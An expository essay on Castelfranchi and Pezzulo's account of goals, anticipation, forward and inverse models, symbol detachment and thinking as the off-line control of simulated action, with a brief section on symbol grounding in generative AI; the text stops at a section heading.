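# Castelfranchi and Pezzulo on anticipation, symbol detachment and goal-directed systems

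## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Giovanni Pezzulo are cognitive scientists at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council. They study goal-directed systems, meaning animals, people and machines that act to bring about some state of the world. Their main thesis is that agents first needed predictions to control their own movements, and that once agents could run the same predictive machinery without moving, they could also plan, imagine and choose deliberately. They set out this argument in *The Symbol Detachment Problem* (2007) and developed it in *Thinking as the Control of Imagination* (2009). With colleagues, they also offered a common framework for research on anticipation in *The Challenge of Anticipation* (2008), and a European project, MindRACES, tested parts of the theory on robots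 and simulated agents.

Whether Castelfranchi and Pezzulo are right that goals require anticipation depends on what counts as a goal. They need a definition that excludes systems that merely end up somewhere reliably, since otherwise a river would have the goal of reaching the sea, and goals plainly wouldn't require anticipation. But the definition can't be limited to creatures that deliberate about the future, because that would make the thesis nearly true by definition.

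### Planners and reactive robots

AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s mostly treated action as planning. A planner holds a symbolic description of the world, a description of the state to reach, and a list of actions with the conditions each one needs and the changes it makes. Before the robot moves, the planner searches for a chain of actions that leads from the first description to the second. The goal is easy to locate in such a machine because a programmer typed it in. But the search is slow, and the description of the world becomes outdated as soon as someone moves a chair. There is also the symbol grounding problem, which is that only the programmer's understanding connects the symbol for a chair to actual chairs.

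Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, concluded in the 1980s that the description itself was the mistake. He built robots in layers that connect sensors to motors fairly directly. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one of them, called Allen. Its bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting objects, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore distant places. Each layer becomes active only when the layer below is not busy. Allen has no model of the world that it could use for goals, planning or reasoning. It is close to a pure reactive agent, which responds to present stimuli without predicting what will follow.

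Like Brooks, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi start from the loop of sensing and moving, but unlike him, they think an account of the mind must also explain how agents act on states that no sensor is currently registering. Castelfranchi had already argued in *Mind as an Anticipatory Device* (2005) that a mind can represent what is false or does not exist and then change the world to match. An agent should revise a belief that doesn't fit the world, but when a goal doesn't fit, it can keep the goal and change the world instead. A purely reactive agent never faces this choice, because nothing in it represents a state of affairs that doesn't hold.

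### Forward and inverse models in one reach

The predictive machinery comes from research on motor control. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, *s* is the present state of the arm and *g* is the desired state, with the hand around the cup.

An inverse model takes *s* and *g* and finds a motor command *u* that is likely to get from *s* to *g*. This is hard because the arm has more joints than the task needs, so many different movements end at the same cup. The motor system therefore selects one by a further criterion, such as low effort, comfortable joint angles or smoothness.

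A forward model works in the other direction. It takes *s* and the command *u* and predicts the sensory result, *ŝ′*. It can do this before the arm moves because the nervous system already has the command. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that motor centres send out a copy of each command, called the efference copy, which the brain can use to predict the movement's effects. Feedback from the eyes and the arm arrives later and provides the actual result, *s′*.

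If both models are good, feeding the inverse model's command to the forward model should give back roughly the desired state: *F*(*s*, *I*(*s*, *g*)) ≈ *g*. The system can also make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The gap between *g* and *s* measures how far the hand still is from the cup, while the gap between *s′* and *ŝ′* is the prediction error. If the cup is heavier than it looks, the arm will rise more slowly than predicted and the prediction error will grow, even though the goal hasn't changed.

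A system can make accurate predictions without having goals. The forward model predicts the result of whatever command it is given, whether that is grasping the cup or knocking it over, without ranking one result above the other.

### Prediction, anticipation, expectation, goal

A prediction is a representation of a future state, whether or not the agent cares about that state. Anticipation is the use of a prediction to shape what the agent does, attends to or decides now. Butz and Pezzulo make nearly the same distinction in *Anticipatory learning* (2011), where the predictions that matter are those relevant to the organism, which it uses to adapt its behaviour. In one of their very low-level examples, an organism that has learned how its own movements feel can ignore those sensations and attend to others.

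Pezzulo (2007) observes in *what is anticipation?* that "expectation" in ordinary English can mean either a forecast or a hope or fear. He and Castelfranchi use the word more narrowly, for a belief about how likely a future event is combined with a goal concerning that event. A farmer with a dry field who reads that it will rain next week has an expectation, while a tourist who reads the same forecast after leaving the area has only a prediction. An expectation can therefore change when either the belief or the goal changes.

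In implicit anticipation, an animal's behaviour suits the future although the animal represents nothing about the future. For example, many birds put on fat before they migrate because the days are changing length. They don't need to foresee the journey, because natural selection has already fitted this response to it. In explicit anticipation, the agent has a representation of what is to come and uses it. Only explicit anticipation meets the definition given above, and from here on "anticipation" without an adjective means the explicit kind.

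*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) describes a goal in the psychological sense as an anticipatory representation of a state of the world that moves and guides action. Castelfranchi insists that it is an ordinary representation used in a particular way. The same visual image of a tidy desk, for example, can serve at one time as a belief about how the desk is and at another as the state to achieve. His reason is that an agent must be able to recognise that it has succeeded, which requires its belief about the present to match its goal.

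This argument seems to establish a bit less than Castelfranchi wants. It shows that goals and beliefs must be comparable, but two quantities can be comparable without being one kind of representation if some mechanism translates between them. Comparability may be enough for his purposes, though, since on this account a representation is a goal because of its role in controlling behaviour.

He also holds that a representation can be a goal without the agent pursuing it. People are happy when their mother kisses them and grieve when she dies, even if they did nothing to bring about the kiss or prevent the death. On his account, the kiss satisfied a goal they had, and the death frustrated one. A goal also doesn't have to be a desire. Turning off the light can be an important goal without giving any pleasure, and many goals are duties that people would rather not have.

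Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, argues that an agent's beliefs determine which of its goals lead to action. For a goal to become an intention, the agent must believe that it is possible, that it won't come about by itself, and that it is preferable to competing goals. The agent must also believe that it knows how to act, or will know when the time comes. His example is someone who decides in February to spend Easter in Capri. That person isn't acting on the decision yet, but it already commits time and money and rules out other plans. If the person stops holding one of the supporting beliefs, for example because the ferries stop running, they put the intention on hold or drop it. Several of these beliefs are about the future, so pursuing a goal involves prediction.

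### TOTE and the ideomotor principle

None of this explains how a representation makes a body move. Castelfranchi and Pezzulo took up that question with Gianluca Baldassarre, Martin Butz and Joachim Hoffmann in *An Analysis of the Ideomotor Principle and TOTE* (Pezzulo et al., 2006), which compares two influential accounts of goal-directed action. In 2007 they published a version that also reviews three computer architectures implementing parts of each account.

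TOTE stands for "test, operate, test, exit". George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed it in 1960, drawing on cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Their best-known illustration is hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, he hits it and tests again, and when it is flush, he stops. In the notation above, the loop continues until the gap between *g* and *s* closes.

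The TOTE loop explains why an action starts, continues and stops, and why the same goal may take three blows with one nail and seven with another. It doesn't explain why the carpenter responds to a protruding nail by hitting it, because whoever specified the loop had already paired that mismatch with hammering. It also explains little about how an agent comes to have the goal.

The ideomotor principle, which Hermann Lotze, Emil Harless and William James worked out in the nineteenth century, is older and starts with movements rather than goals. For example, an infant waves an arm for no particular reason and a rattle sounds. The infant's brain associates the movement with the sound, and later the idea of the sound calls up the movement. Hommel and Eder (2024) still state the principle this way, saying that people represent actions by their perceivable outcomes. On this view, infants acquire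 possible goals as they find out what their movements do, rather than starting with a stock of goals that they are too clumsy to reach.

The ideomotor principle explains how a desired effect selects an action, which TOTE leaves unexplained. In its simple form, however, it lacks TOTE's account of how the agent checks whether the action worked. The five authors concluded that the two accounts are complementary. In *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour discussed below, Hommel (2021) reaches the same conclusion about ideomotor theory and the descendants of TOTE. He suggests that a single code for an action's effect selects the action before the movement and afterwards serves as the standard for judging the result.

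The ideomotor principle fits well with Castelfranchi's view that one representation can have several uses. The infant's link between movement and sound is a prediction when read forwards (wave, and the rattle will sound) and a means of pursuing a goal when read backwards (to hear the rattle, wave). But the principle fits badly with his claim that there can be goals nobody is pursuing. If the idea of an effect is enough to start the action, thinking about the rattle should make the arm move. There must also be something that can hold the movement back, which the principle alone doesn't include.

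*Hierarchy of idea-guided action and perception-guided movement* (2012) raises a separate objection, that ideomotor theory concentrates on the direct perceptual consequences of a movement and neglects the conceptual goals above them. Someone can want to quench her thirst without picturing any particular hand movement. Hommel answers that an agent can specify an effect more or less precisely. A vague specification activates many stored actions, which then compete, while a precise one activates few. He cites a review by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner which supports the view that people tend to monitor what they are doing at the broadest level available and move to finer levels when something goes wrong. This may well answer the objection for actions such as drinking. It is less clear that it does so for a goal such as spending Easter in Capri, since most of what that goal requires has no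 fixed look or feel.

### The thermostat

A room thermostat is about the simplest device that runs a TOTE loop. It has a sensor and a set-point, say 20 degrees, and it switches the boiler on when the room is colder than that. Castelfranchi counts the set-point as a true goal in the cybernetic sense. He calls saving fuel a pseudo-goal, a way of working that the designer built in. Engineers design heating systems to waste as little fuel as possible, so an observer might describe fuel economy as one of the system's aims, but no part of the system represents fuel economy or acts when it falls short.

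He applies the same distinction to people. On his view, people do not generally have the goal of maximising their utility, keeping their beliefs consistent or feeling pleasure. Human minds work in ways that tend to produce these results while the person pursues something specific, such as esteem, power or love. Biological functions are similar. People eat because they are hungry, for pleasure or out of habit, and they did so for millennia before anyone knew about protein.

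However, the thermostat casts doubt on the link between goals and anticipation. A thermostat wired to a broken boiler keeps its set-point of 20 degrees but contains no prediction of what the room will do. Pezzulo (2007), in *the kinds and roles of anticipations*, asserts that any goal-directed system is necessarily anticipatory, because a representation of the goal state drives it, whereas plenty of anticipatory behaviour is not goal-directed. The forward model has already shown that the second claim is right. The first is true only if representing a state that doesn't yet hold is enough for anticipation, which it isn't by the definitions above.

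It seems that an agent can have a goal, in the minimal sense, without predicting anything. The thesis has to be about a richer sort of goal, one that the agent can hold without pursuing, weigh against others, and give up as hopeless. The thermostat can do none of this. Any large enough mismatch switches on the boiler, and the thermostat has no beliefs about its prospects that could prevent this. In Castelfranchi's account, the beliefs that let an agent manage its goals in these ways are largely predictions, so the thesis is much easier to defend for goals of this richer sort than for every system with a set-point.

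### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles that are even simpler than the thermostat. One is a cart with two light sensors in front and a motor on each side at the back. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, so that more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up. If each sensor is instead wired to the motor on its own side, the cart turns away. Most people who watched the two carts would say that one attacks lamps and the other is afraid of them.

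Nothing in either cart represents being at the lamp, and neither cart compares anything with a desired state, so on the authors' definition they have no goals, however purposeful they look. In Castelfranchi's terms, reaching the lamp is at most a pseudo-goal. The difference shows when someone wants to change the behaviour. To make the thermostat aim at 18 degrees, a person turns the dial and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. The cart has no such dial, so a person has to rewire it to make it seek the dark.

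The line is not perfectly sharp. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the "representation" of 20 degrees may be nothing more than the position of a screw against a strip of metal, and one can fairly ask why a screw represents something when a wire doesn't. Müller raises a similar point about Allen. The states of its logic gates depend on the world, so one could say that they represent it. Castelfranchi and Pezzulo's best reply is probably that a part's function matters more than its material. The screw sets the standard against which the device measures the room's temperature, and no part of the cart has that function.

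### Hommel's evidence about people

Hommel uses the vehicles to criticise how psychologists explain behaviour. He recalls an experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. He warns that scientists are prone to the same habit. When behaviour makes sense in the light of a goal, they assume that the goal is in the agent's head and then use it to explain the behaviour. Human action could in principle be like that of the vehicles, but he thinks that three bodies of evidence show that people are different.

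People start a movement faster when its expected consequences are compatible with it, for instance in location. In brain-imaging studies by Simone Kühn and colleagues, participants made movements that caused pictures of faces or houses to appear. The brain areas that code for each kind of picture became active before the movement that produced it.

In experiments, people who press the wrong key often press the right one immediately, without being prompted. Even when they don't, they are slower on the next trial. This would be hard to explain if they had no representation of what they were supposed to do, or never compared it with what they did.

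Hommel admits that these results don't prove that people have goals. The activity in the face area could be a by-product with no role in causing the movement. Even an action that a stimulus triggers directly could come with a prediction of its outcome and a check afterwards. He considers it decisive that people behave differently in the same circumstances, which a stimulus alone can't explain. They eat more when they are hungry, and even the most sociable person sometimes wants to be alone.

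Castelfranchi had raised much the same difficulty in 2014, when he asked whether neuroscience could distinguish the mere anticipation of a benefit from an anticipation that serves as a goal. Someone who takes a job for the salary may also foresee, and welcome, the shorter commute. A brain scan that detected both anticipations would not show which one motivated her. Castelfranchi wants to identify the outcomes that are necessary and sufficient for the action.

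Experiments on animal learning come closer to testing this than brain scans do. In work that Anthony Dickinson described in 1985, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting them eat their fill. Some rats stop pressing, which suggests that a representation of the food was guiding them. Rats with a lot of training keep pressing. An observer who had seen only the training would have said that both groups pressed the lever to get food, and would have been wrong about the second group.

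The authors' definition can therefore answer Hommel's warning quite well. It doesn't rely on inferring a goal from purposeful-looking behaviour, and it implies a testable prediction that behaviour should change when the goal changes and the stimuli stay the same. It also doesn't require a special kind of mental object. Hommel locates a goal in the interplay between codes for action effects and the processes that use them, which is fairly close to Castelfranchi's view of a goal as an ordinary representation used in a particular way.

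In Hommel's GOALIATH, criteria from many sources (biological drives, acquired needs, an experimenter's instructions) influence the choice of action at the same time, and the chosen action is a compromise among them. An agent reaching for a cup may be selecting for "cup", "fast" and "little effort" together. Castelfranchi agrees that several goals compete, and he rejects theories in which a single master goal controls behaviour. But he would ask whether the agent represents each criterion as a state to achieve or merely works in a way that favours it, as a heating system favours low fuel use. Hommel can predict which action the agent will choose without answering this question, but Castelfranchi needs the answer to determine which of the criteria are goals.

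## How an agent comes to represent what is not present

A carpenter who wants a nail flush with the wood has to represent a flush nail while looking at one that sticks up. The state he wants doesn't exist yet, so it can't affect his senses. Castelfranchi and Pezzulo's definition of a goal doesn't explain how anything inside an agent could be about such a state. They explain this by starting from an older puzzle about how symbols get their meaning.

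### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, criticised the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its output means something to the people who read it, as the words in a book do, but nothing to the computer. Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that the symbols would have meaning once someone connected the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

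His own proposal starts from the senses. To tell two horses apart, a person only needs to compare the shapes they cast on the retina. To call something a horse, the person also needs a detector, innate or learned, for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The symbol "horse" names whatever this detector picks out. Once some symbols are connected to detectors in this way, others can get their meaning from descriptions that use them. For example, someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn what a zebra is without having seen one.

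Researchers in situated and embodied cognition, who study the mind as part of a body acting in its surroundings, give a related answer that puts more weight on action. When a robot chases a ball, each movement changes what its camera picks up, and the new image changes the next movement. While this continues, it seems fairly clear that the robot's internal states are about the ball. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi accept this answer for states that arise while an agent is interacting with its environment.

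### Drawing the bridge before building it

Their theory depends on states for which this answer seems to fail. An engineer who draws the plan of a bridge is in contact with paper and pencil, but not with the bridge, which doesn't exist yet. She can lengthen a span, decide that it would sag, and shorten it before anyone starts building. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi use the plan of a bridge as an example of what they call the symbol detachment problem, the question of how and why agents that live by sensing and moving develop representations that don't depend on what they are sensing and doing now, yet are still about the world.

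Harnad's account explains how an agent can represent some absent things through descriptions, as in the zebra example, but not how an animal without language chooses between two routes to food. In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo (2011) objects more generally that representations built from the senses inform the agent about the present scene, while an agent with a goal also needs to know what would happen if it acted.

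The bridge example involves two abilities, which Pezzulo and Castelfranchi distinguish in the first note of their 2007 paper. Detachment is having representations that current stimuli don't cause. Disengagement is acting on representations before, or instead of, acting on the world. A man walking down a dark staircase who expects one more step has a detached representation, but he isn't disengaged, because he is using it to place his foot. The engineer has detached representations and is also disengaged. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi add that such thinking still ultimately serves action in the environment, and they don't claim that it is the only kind of cognition or a privileged one.

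### From controlling movement to thinking

Their answer to the "why" question is that agents didn't first acquire detached representations in order to think. Controlling a body already required them. With the details that Pezzulo supplied in 2011, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that controls its movements needs predictions that current stimuli don't cause. Feedback from the eyes and limbs arrives late, so the motor system has to work with an estimate of it.
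2. Feedback ties these predictions to the world, because the agent can compare each prediction with what actually happens.
3. The agent can run the same mechanisms off-line, while it withholds the movement.
4. The predictions keep their content when the mechanisms run off-line.
5. Planning, imagining and reasoning developed by reusing these mechanisms. Biologists call this exaptation, meaning that a trait which served one function takes on another.

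The claim about movement control is plausible but needs qualifying. A forward model starts from the present state of the arm, so current stimuli contribute to its prediction. Only the predicted sensation can't contribute, because it hasn't happened yet. Detachment during a reach is therefore slight. It grows when the system uses one prediction as the starting point for the next, and after several rounds the current stimuli have little influence on the result. This probably helps the account of detachment, since it makes the change from controlling a reach to imagining one gradual.

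### How a prediction comes to be about something

Pezzulo's theory of content depends on feedback. On his account, to believe that the cat is on the mat is to be disposed to act in certain ways and to expect certain results. If the agent looks at the mat, it expects to see the cat, and if it moves the mat, it expects the cat to move too. As in Harnad's account, the world causes some of the agent's internal states, but the agent also predicts how the world will respond to its actions. Their success or failure shows whether the belief was correct.

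This lets Pezzulo address the old problem of how a representation can be false. Suppose an agent mistakes a cushion for the cat. On a simple causal theory, a representation is about whatever caused it, so the agent's representation is about the cushion and is correct. On Pezzulo's theory, the agent expects the thing on the mat to behave like a cat, and it will find out that it was wrong when it strokes the cushion.

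He explains factual knowledge in the same way. Knowing how to lift a cup includes a prediction of how heavy it will feel, and at first only the process that controls the lifting can use that prediction. Imagining the lift makes the prediction available for other purposes, such as saying which of two cups is heavier. Similarly, people often find it easiest to say which finger they use for the Ctrl key by imagining pressing it. Pezzulo cites an experiment by Coello and colleagues (2008), in which participants judged by eye whether they could reach a target. They did better when the experimenters stimulated their motor cortex magnetically, especially with targets near the limit of their reach. The motor system seems to contribute to the judgement, although few factual judgements are as close to action as this one.

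Pezzulo also holds that something is a representation only if the agent can use it independently of the current situation. The image on the retina and the neural circuits that produce the rhythm of walking don't meet this condition. A thermostat's set-point presumably doesn't either, since the thermostat can use it only to regulate the room's temperature. Yet Castelfranchi counts the set-point as a true goal, and he defines goals as representations. His criterion conflicts with Pezzulo's unless there is more than one kind of goal.

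### The hidden ball and two senses of "goal"

The 2007 paper distinguishes two senses of "goal" and places them at different stages of detachment. Its clearest example of these stages is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi follow Jean Piaget in writing that children at first lack object permanence. Children then develop implicit anticipation and can keep track of a ball through continuous coupling with it, for example by following it with their eyes. Later, they form a representation of the ball that is separate from the tracking. A child can then mean "take that ball" and not just "take a ball". She can also think about a ball that she has never seen or that doesn't exist, and take another person's perspective on it.

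Castelfranchi and Pezzulo point out that development is hard to study because an ability can look like one skill that steadily improves while the mechanism behind it changes. If infants can pass a test by tracking a ball, their success isn't evidence that they have a detached representation of it.

"Goal" can refer to a state that guides an action in progress or to an outcome that an agent conceives apart from any immediate action. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi quote Vittorio Gallese and Thomas Metzinger (2003), who discuss both senses in connection with the monkey brain. For a monkey, the goal of grasping is mostly the successful grasp itself, and it overlaps almost completely with the control of the movement. But some neurons code for grasping an object whether the monkey uses its hand or its mouth, which Gallese and Metzinger see as the beginning of a more abstract kind of goal. A set-point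 resembles a goal that guides an action in progress, while spending Easter in Capri is clearly a detached goal.

Castelfranchi and Pezzulo don't derive every goal from bodily drives. People can come to value money independently of any immediate need, and they acquire many goals by imitating others or adopting their culture's practices. In *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing*, Pezzulo (2017) explains that people buy food when they aren't hungry because they have learned how buying food relates to later hunger, so they can act before the hunger comes. He admits that an ascetic's goals are harder to trace to bodily needs. He also concedes that a goal like buying food requires the brain to build additional, higher levels of its internal model. Off-line reuse of a control mechanism is therefore only part of the explanation for such goals.

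### Twenty steps without feedback

The claim that predictions keep their content when used off-line needs the most defence. Pezzulo writes that an agent can eventually correct a false representation as long as the interaction continues, but an agent that is only imagining has stopped interacting. He accepts that knowledge from simulation can be less reliable, because the agent misses much of the information that failed actions would have provided.

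Suppose an agent imagines a sequence of 20 steps and predicts each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 20 predictions are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of an unbroken run falls below one half at the fourteenth step. An agent that actually takes the steps is just as likely to make a mistake, but it notices each one and predicts the next step from where it really is, so its twentieth prediction is still right 95% of the time. If mistakes carry forward in imagination, the twentieth imagined state is right only about 36% of the time. Real cases can be better or worse. Someone imagining the walk home may forget a crossing and still end up in the right street, while an early wrong turn can make every later step wrong.

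An inaccurate prediction still has content. If someone imagines the pharmacy on the wrong corner, her thought is false and unreliable, but it must be about the pharmacy to be false at all. On Pezzulo's theory, success in action decides whether a representation is correct, so he has to explain what gives her thought its content while she is sitting at home. He answers that off-line mechanisms keep their reference to possible actions because they originated as control mechanisms, and that they still allow the agent to compare predictions with perceptions, as she could by walking to the corner and looking.

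This works well for familiar streets, since earlier walks have tested her model of them. The bridge is a harder case because nobody has stood on it. But the engineer has dealt with beams and loads before, and these tested parts may give the new combination its content, much as "horse" and "stripes" do for "zebra". The answer is least convincing for abstract concepts and the distant past, where the agent cannot test the thought by acting. Pezzulo suggests that people then rely on a division of labour, in which other people's experience connects the belief to the world. That may be right, but the agent's own predictive mechanisms then no longer provide all of the content.

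Evidence also suggests that off-line thinking can't always use the information the motor system uses. Pezzulo cites Zago and Lacquaniti (2005), who report that people interact very accurately with falling objects but are poor at judging and describing how objects fall. An accurate model seems to guide their hands without being available to explicit judgement. Pezzulo acknowledges that it is unclear which information can pass from a simulation to other processes.

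### Which comes first, action or the inner model?

Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence of detachment, but they complicate Castelfranchi and Pezzulo's account. As a rat moves through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at a particular place. The same sequences occur while the rat sleeps, when nothing in the maze is stimulating it. But some sequences occur before the rat has visited the place. Pezzulo therefore considers the possibility that internal models can run spontaneously from the beginning, and that learning aligns this activity with the environment.

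In the 2007 account, predictions first serve the control of action and later become available without it. If spontaneous activity comes first, an individual animal has to connect its models to the world by acting, rather than learn to detach them from action. Control mechanisms could still have appeared before imagination in evolution, even if that order doesn't hold in the life of each rat, and in either case action would tie the models to the world.

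### Brooks, Mahon and Caramazza, and "ungrounding"

Brooks claimed that the world is its own best representation. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi reply that the environment is noisy and complex, much of its information is hard to get at, and in many cases it isn't a representation at all. They accuse Brooks of confusing the thing known with the means of knowing it, a distinction they take from Thomas Aquinas. Brooks could drop the word "representation" and still hold that looking takes less work than modelling. But an agent can't look at something that doesn't exist yet. Pezzulo (2011) cites an experiment by Rosenbaum and colleagues (1990), in which people picked up a cylinder with an awkward grip if this let them finish in a comfortable posture. Their grip therefore depended on a posture they hadn't yet reached. A well-practised habit might produce the same choice, though, so the result is better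 evidence that people weren't simply reacting to the object than that they used a detached representation.

Mahon and Caramazza (2005) object to theories that go to the opposite extreme and put all conceptual knowledge in the sensorimotor system. Gallese and George Lakoff had argued that this system does all the integration that concepts require, without higher association areas. Mahon and Caramazza point to evidence that the brain organises memory partly by category, separating natural objects from artefacts, which would be hard to explain if concepts were just collections of sensory and motor properties. Perhaps the brain recodes what it learns through the senses into a more abstract format, in which case motor activity during thinking could be just a side effect.

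Pezzulo replies that nobody has explained how recoded representations would keep their aboutness, and that there is no real evidence for abstract formats in the brain. But the lack of an explanation doesn't show that recoding doesn't happen. In *The mechanics of embodiment* (Pezzulo, Barsalou and colleagues, 2011), a fictional modeller suggests that a visual image of an apple may be enough for deciding how to grasp it, but too poor for reasoning about the price of apples. This objection probably doesn't defeat the 2007 argument, which concerns how agents first came to represent absent things and doesn't require every concept to remain in the motor system.

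Rączaszek-Leonardi and Deacon (2018), in *Ungrounding symbols in language development*, think that researchers have made the relation between symbols and the body harder to explain by posing the problem badly. In *Language Development From an Ecological Perspective*, which they wrote with Nomikou and Rohlfing, they instead treat a child's early words as already grounded and ask how these words gain symbolic properties, which they call the "ungrounding" problem. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2007) also reverse Harnad's question, but they look for the answer in predictions that serve movement, not in language development.

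The two accounts may partly explain different things. Pezzulo argues that representation begins before language, and a child who looks for a hidden ball doesn't need a word for it. But a prediction from a forward model isn't yet a symbol in Harnad's sense, an arbitrary token that combines with others according to rules. Pezzulo admits there is no evidence yet that simulations can combine as freely and systematically as symbols do. The 2007 argument therefore explains the detachment of representations better than the detachment of symbols, and it doesn't rule out an account that starts from language.

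### Generative AI

Pezzulo has since applied these ideas about grounding to generative AI, in papers without Castelfranchi. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues compare systems such as large language models with living organisms. Both have generative models, which can produce data like those they learned from. An organism also has to use its model to predict and control the sensory results of its actions, so it can keep testing the model by intervening in the world. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding and that the passive models of generative AI lack it.

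Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, give the example of a robot asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. Developers often build such robots by adding vision and action to a pretrained language model. People learn in the opposite order. They handle breakable things before they know the word "fragile", so the word is already connected to experience when they learn it.

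However, Pezzulo and colleagues are more cautious here than in 2024. They say it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that passive and active learning might lead to similar representations in domains such as space. They also do not claim to know which features of biological learning are essential.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), supports this caution. They found that connections between words and information about the environment can develop in models even when no training objective specifically rewards them. They traced these connections to the middle layers, where components called attention heads gather the environmental information that helps to predict a word. The effect appeared in transformers and state-space models but not in unidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network.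 This is evidence that prediction alone can produce some kind of grounding, but it doesn't refute Pezzulo's position, because his kind of grounding requires an agent to predict the effects of its own actions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise Harnad's question again for models trained only on text, asking whether the vectors inside them are ever about dogs or rainstorms. *Predictive Minds* (2023) describes language models as fitting active inference, the theory of brain and behaviour that Pezzulo and colleagues use, except that the models lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. It suggests that this loop might soon close. Language models used as software agents now get some such feedback, for example when they run a program and read the error message. The contrast that Pezzulo and colleagues drew in 2024 therefore applies to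 some ways of training and using these models more than to others.

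## Thinking as control of simulated action

In 2009 Pezzulo and Castelfranchi proposed that thinking is imagining that is controlled in the same way as a movement. Running predictions off-line isn't enough for thinking, because without control the predictions could drift, as they do in a daydream. The argument starts with a system that performs a single action and adds parts until the system can think.

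### The driver and the speedometer

Pezzulo and Castelfranchi illustrate control with a driver who has decided to keep her speedometer at 120 km/h. She presses the pedal harder going uphill and eases off going downhill, so her foot moves a good deal while the reading hardly changes. They follow William Powers's 1973 control theory of behaviour in saying that she controls what she perceives rather than what she does.

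In their model, the driver doesn't compare the raw reading with 120. A filter combines feedback from the senses with the forward model's prediction, and she compares the resulting estimate with her goal. A simple filter of this kind is

estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction),

where *K* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the reading counts. Suppose she predicts 116 from the pressure on the pedal, the speedometer shows 112, and *K* is 0.5. The estimate is 116 + 0.5 × (112 − 116) = 114, so she is 6 km/h short and presses harder. A good filter lowers *K* when the reading is unreliable and raises it when the predictions are poor.

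Pezzulo and Castelfranchi conclude that there is no pure perception, since part of each estimate is imagined. In their example, if the driver closes her eyes, *K* drops to 0, the estimate is 116, and she controls an imagined speedometer. She will press the pedal until the imagined reading reaches 120, even if a steep hill has slowed the real car to 100. The loop works as it did before, so controlling something imaginary doesn't require a new mechanism. But this is not yet thinking, because she is still pressing the pedal.

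### Choosing between actions

Someone holding a cup of wine can drink the wine or throw it at somebody, but can't do both. In 2011, Pezzulo described how such a choice could work. Pairs of inverse and forward models, which he calls schemas, compete for control of the body. A schema becomes more active when its predictions match sensory input, or when another schema has created the conditions it needs, as reaching for a cup does for grasping it. This favours actions that are likely to succeed. Drinking and throwing could both succeed, so the system also needs motivation to choose between them. Thirst favours drinking, and the desire to hit somebody favours throwing.

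According to the 2009 paper, a system that selects among actions also needs inhibition, progress monitoring and working memory. Psychologists call these executive functions and often treat them as higher faculties that supervise action, but even a fairly simple system would need them. It has to hold back from throwing an object while it drinks from it. It has to notice when an action isn't closing the gap, or it will persist with a hopeless one. And it has to keep the goal available while it perceives other things, as when someone looking for a cup sees a shelf of plates. Inhibition also explains how an agent can think of an effect without starting the movement, which the ideomotor principle could not explain.

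### Running the loop without moving

To take the loop off-line, the system suppresses incoming sensations and blocks outgoing commands, while the inverse and forward models keep working. If *ŝ*₀ is the imagined starting state and *g* the goal, the inverse model produces a command, *u*₁ = *I*(*ŝ*₀, *g*), and the forward model predicts its result, *ŝ*₁ = *F*(*ŝ*₀, *u*₁). The inverse model then uses *ŝ*₁ in place of feedback to produce the next command.

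Suppose the driver is sitting at home and thinking about overtaking a lorry. She imagines travelling at 100 and wants to reach 120. Her inverse model produces the command to press the pedal, but the command doesn't reach her foot. A copy goes to her forward model, which predicts a speed of 109. She then imagines pressing further, and the model predicts 116 and then 120.

Pezzulo and Castelfranchi claim that thinking consists essentially in controlling simulations like this one. Any such claim has to explain how people can learn from what they imagine if they choose what to imagine. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan discusses this puzzle in *On Choosing What to Imagine*. He looks for an answer in the interplay between a person's intentions and the constraints on what she then imagines, drawing partly on control theory. The off-line loop shows how this could work, because the driver chooses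 to imagine overtaking but not what her forward model predicts. If the model is accurate and predicts that she will still be beside the lorry when the road bends, she has learned something.

Planning in this way affects later action without fixing its details. It re-enacts the schemas for the action, which primes them and the relevant features of objects. Someone may still plan to grasp an object with her left hand and then use her right because the object is no longer within reach of the left. Some simulations are abstract enough to leave open which hand to use. Pezzulo and Castelfranchi also point out that one movement can serve goals at several levels. Bringing the hands quickly together can be clapping, showing enthusiasm, or helping to elect a president. A plan can therefore specify the goal and leave the choice of movement until the time of action.

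### Evidence from imagined movements

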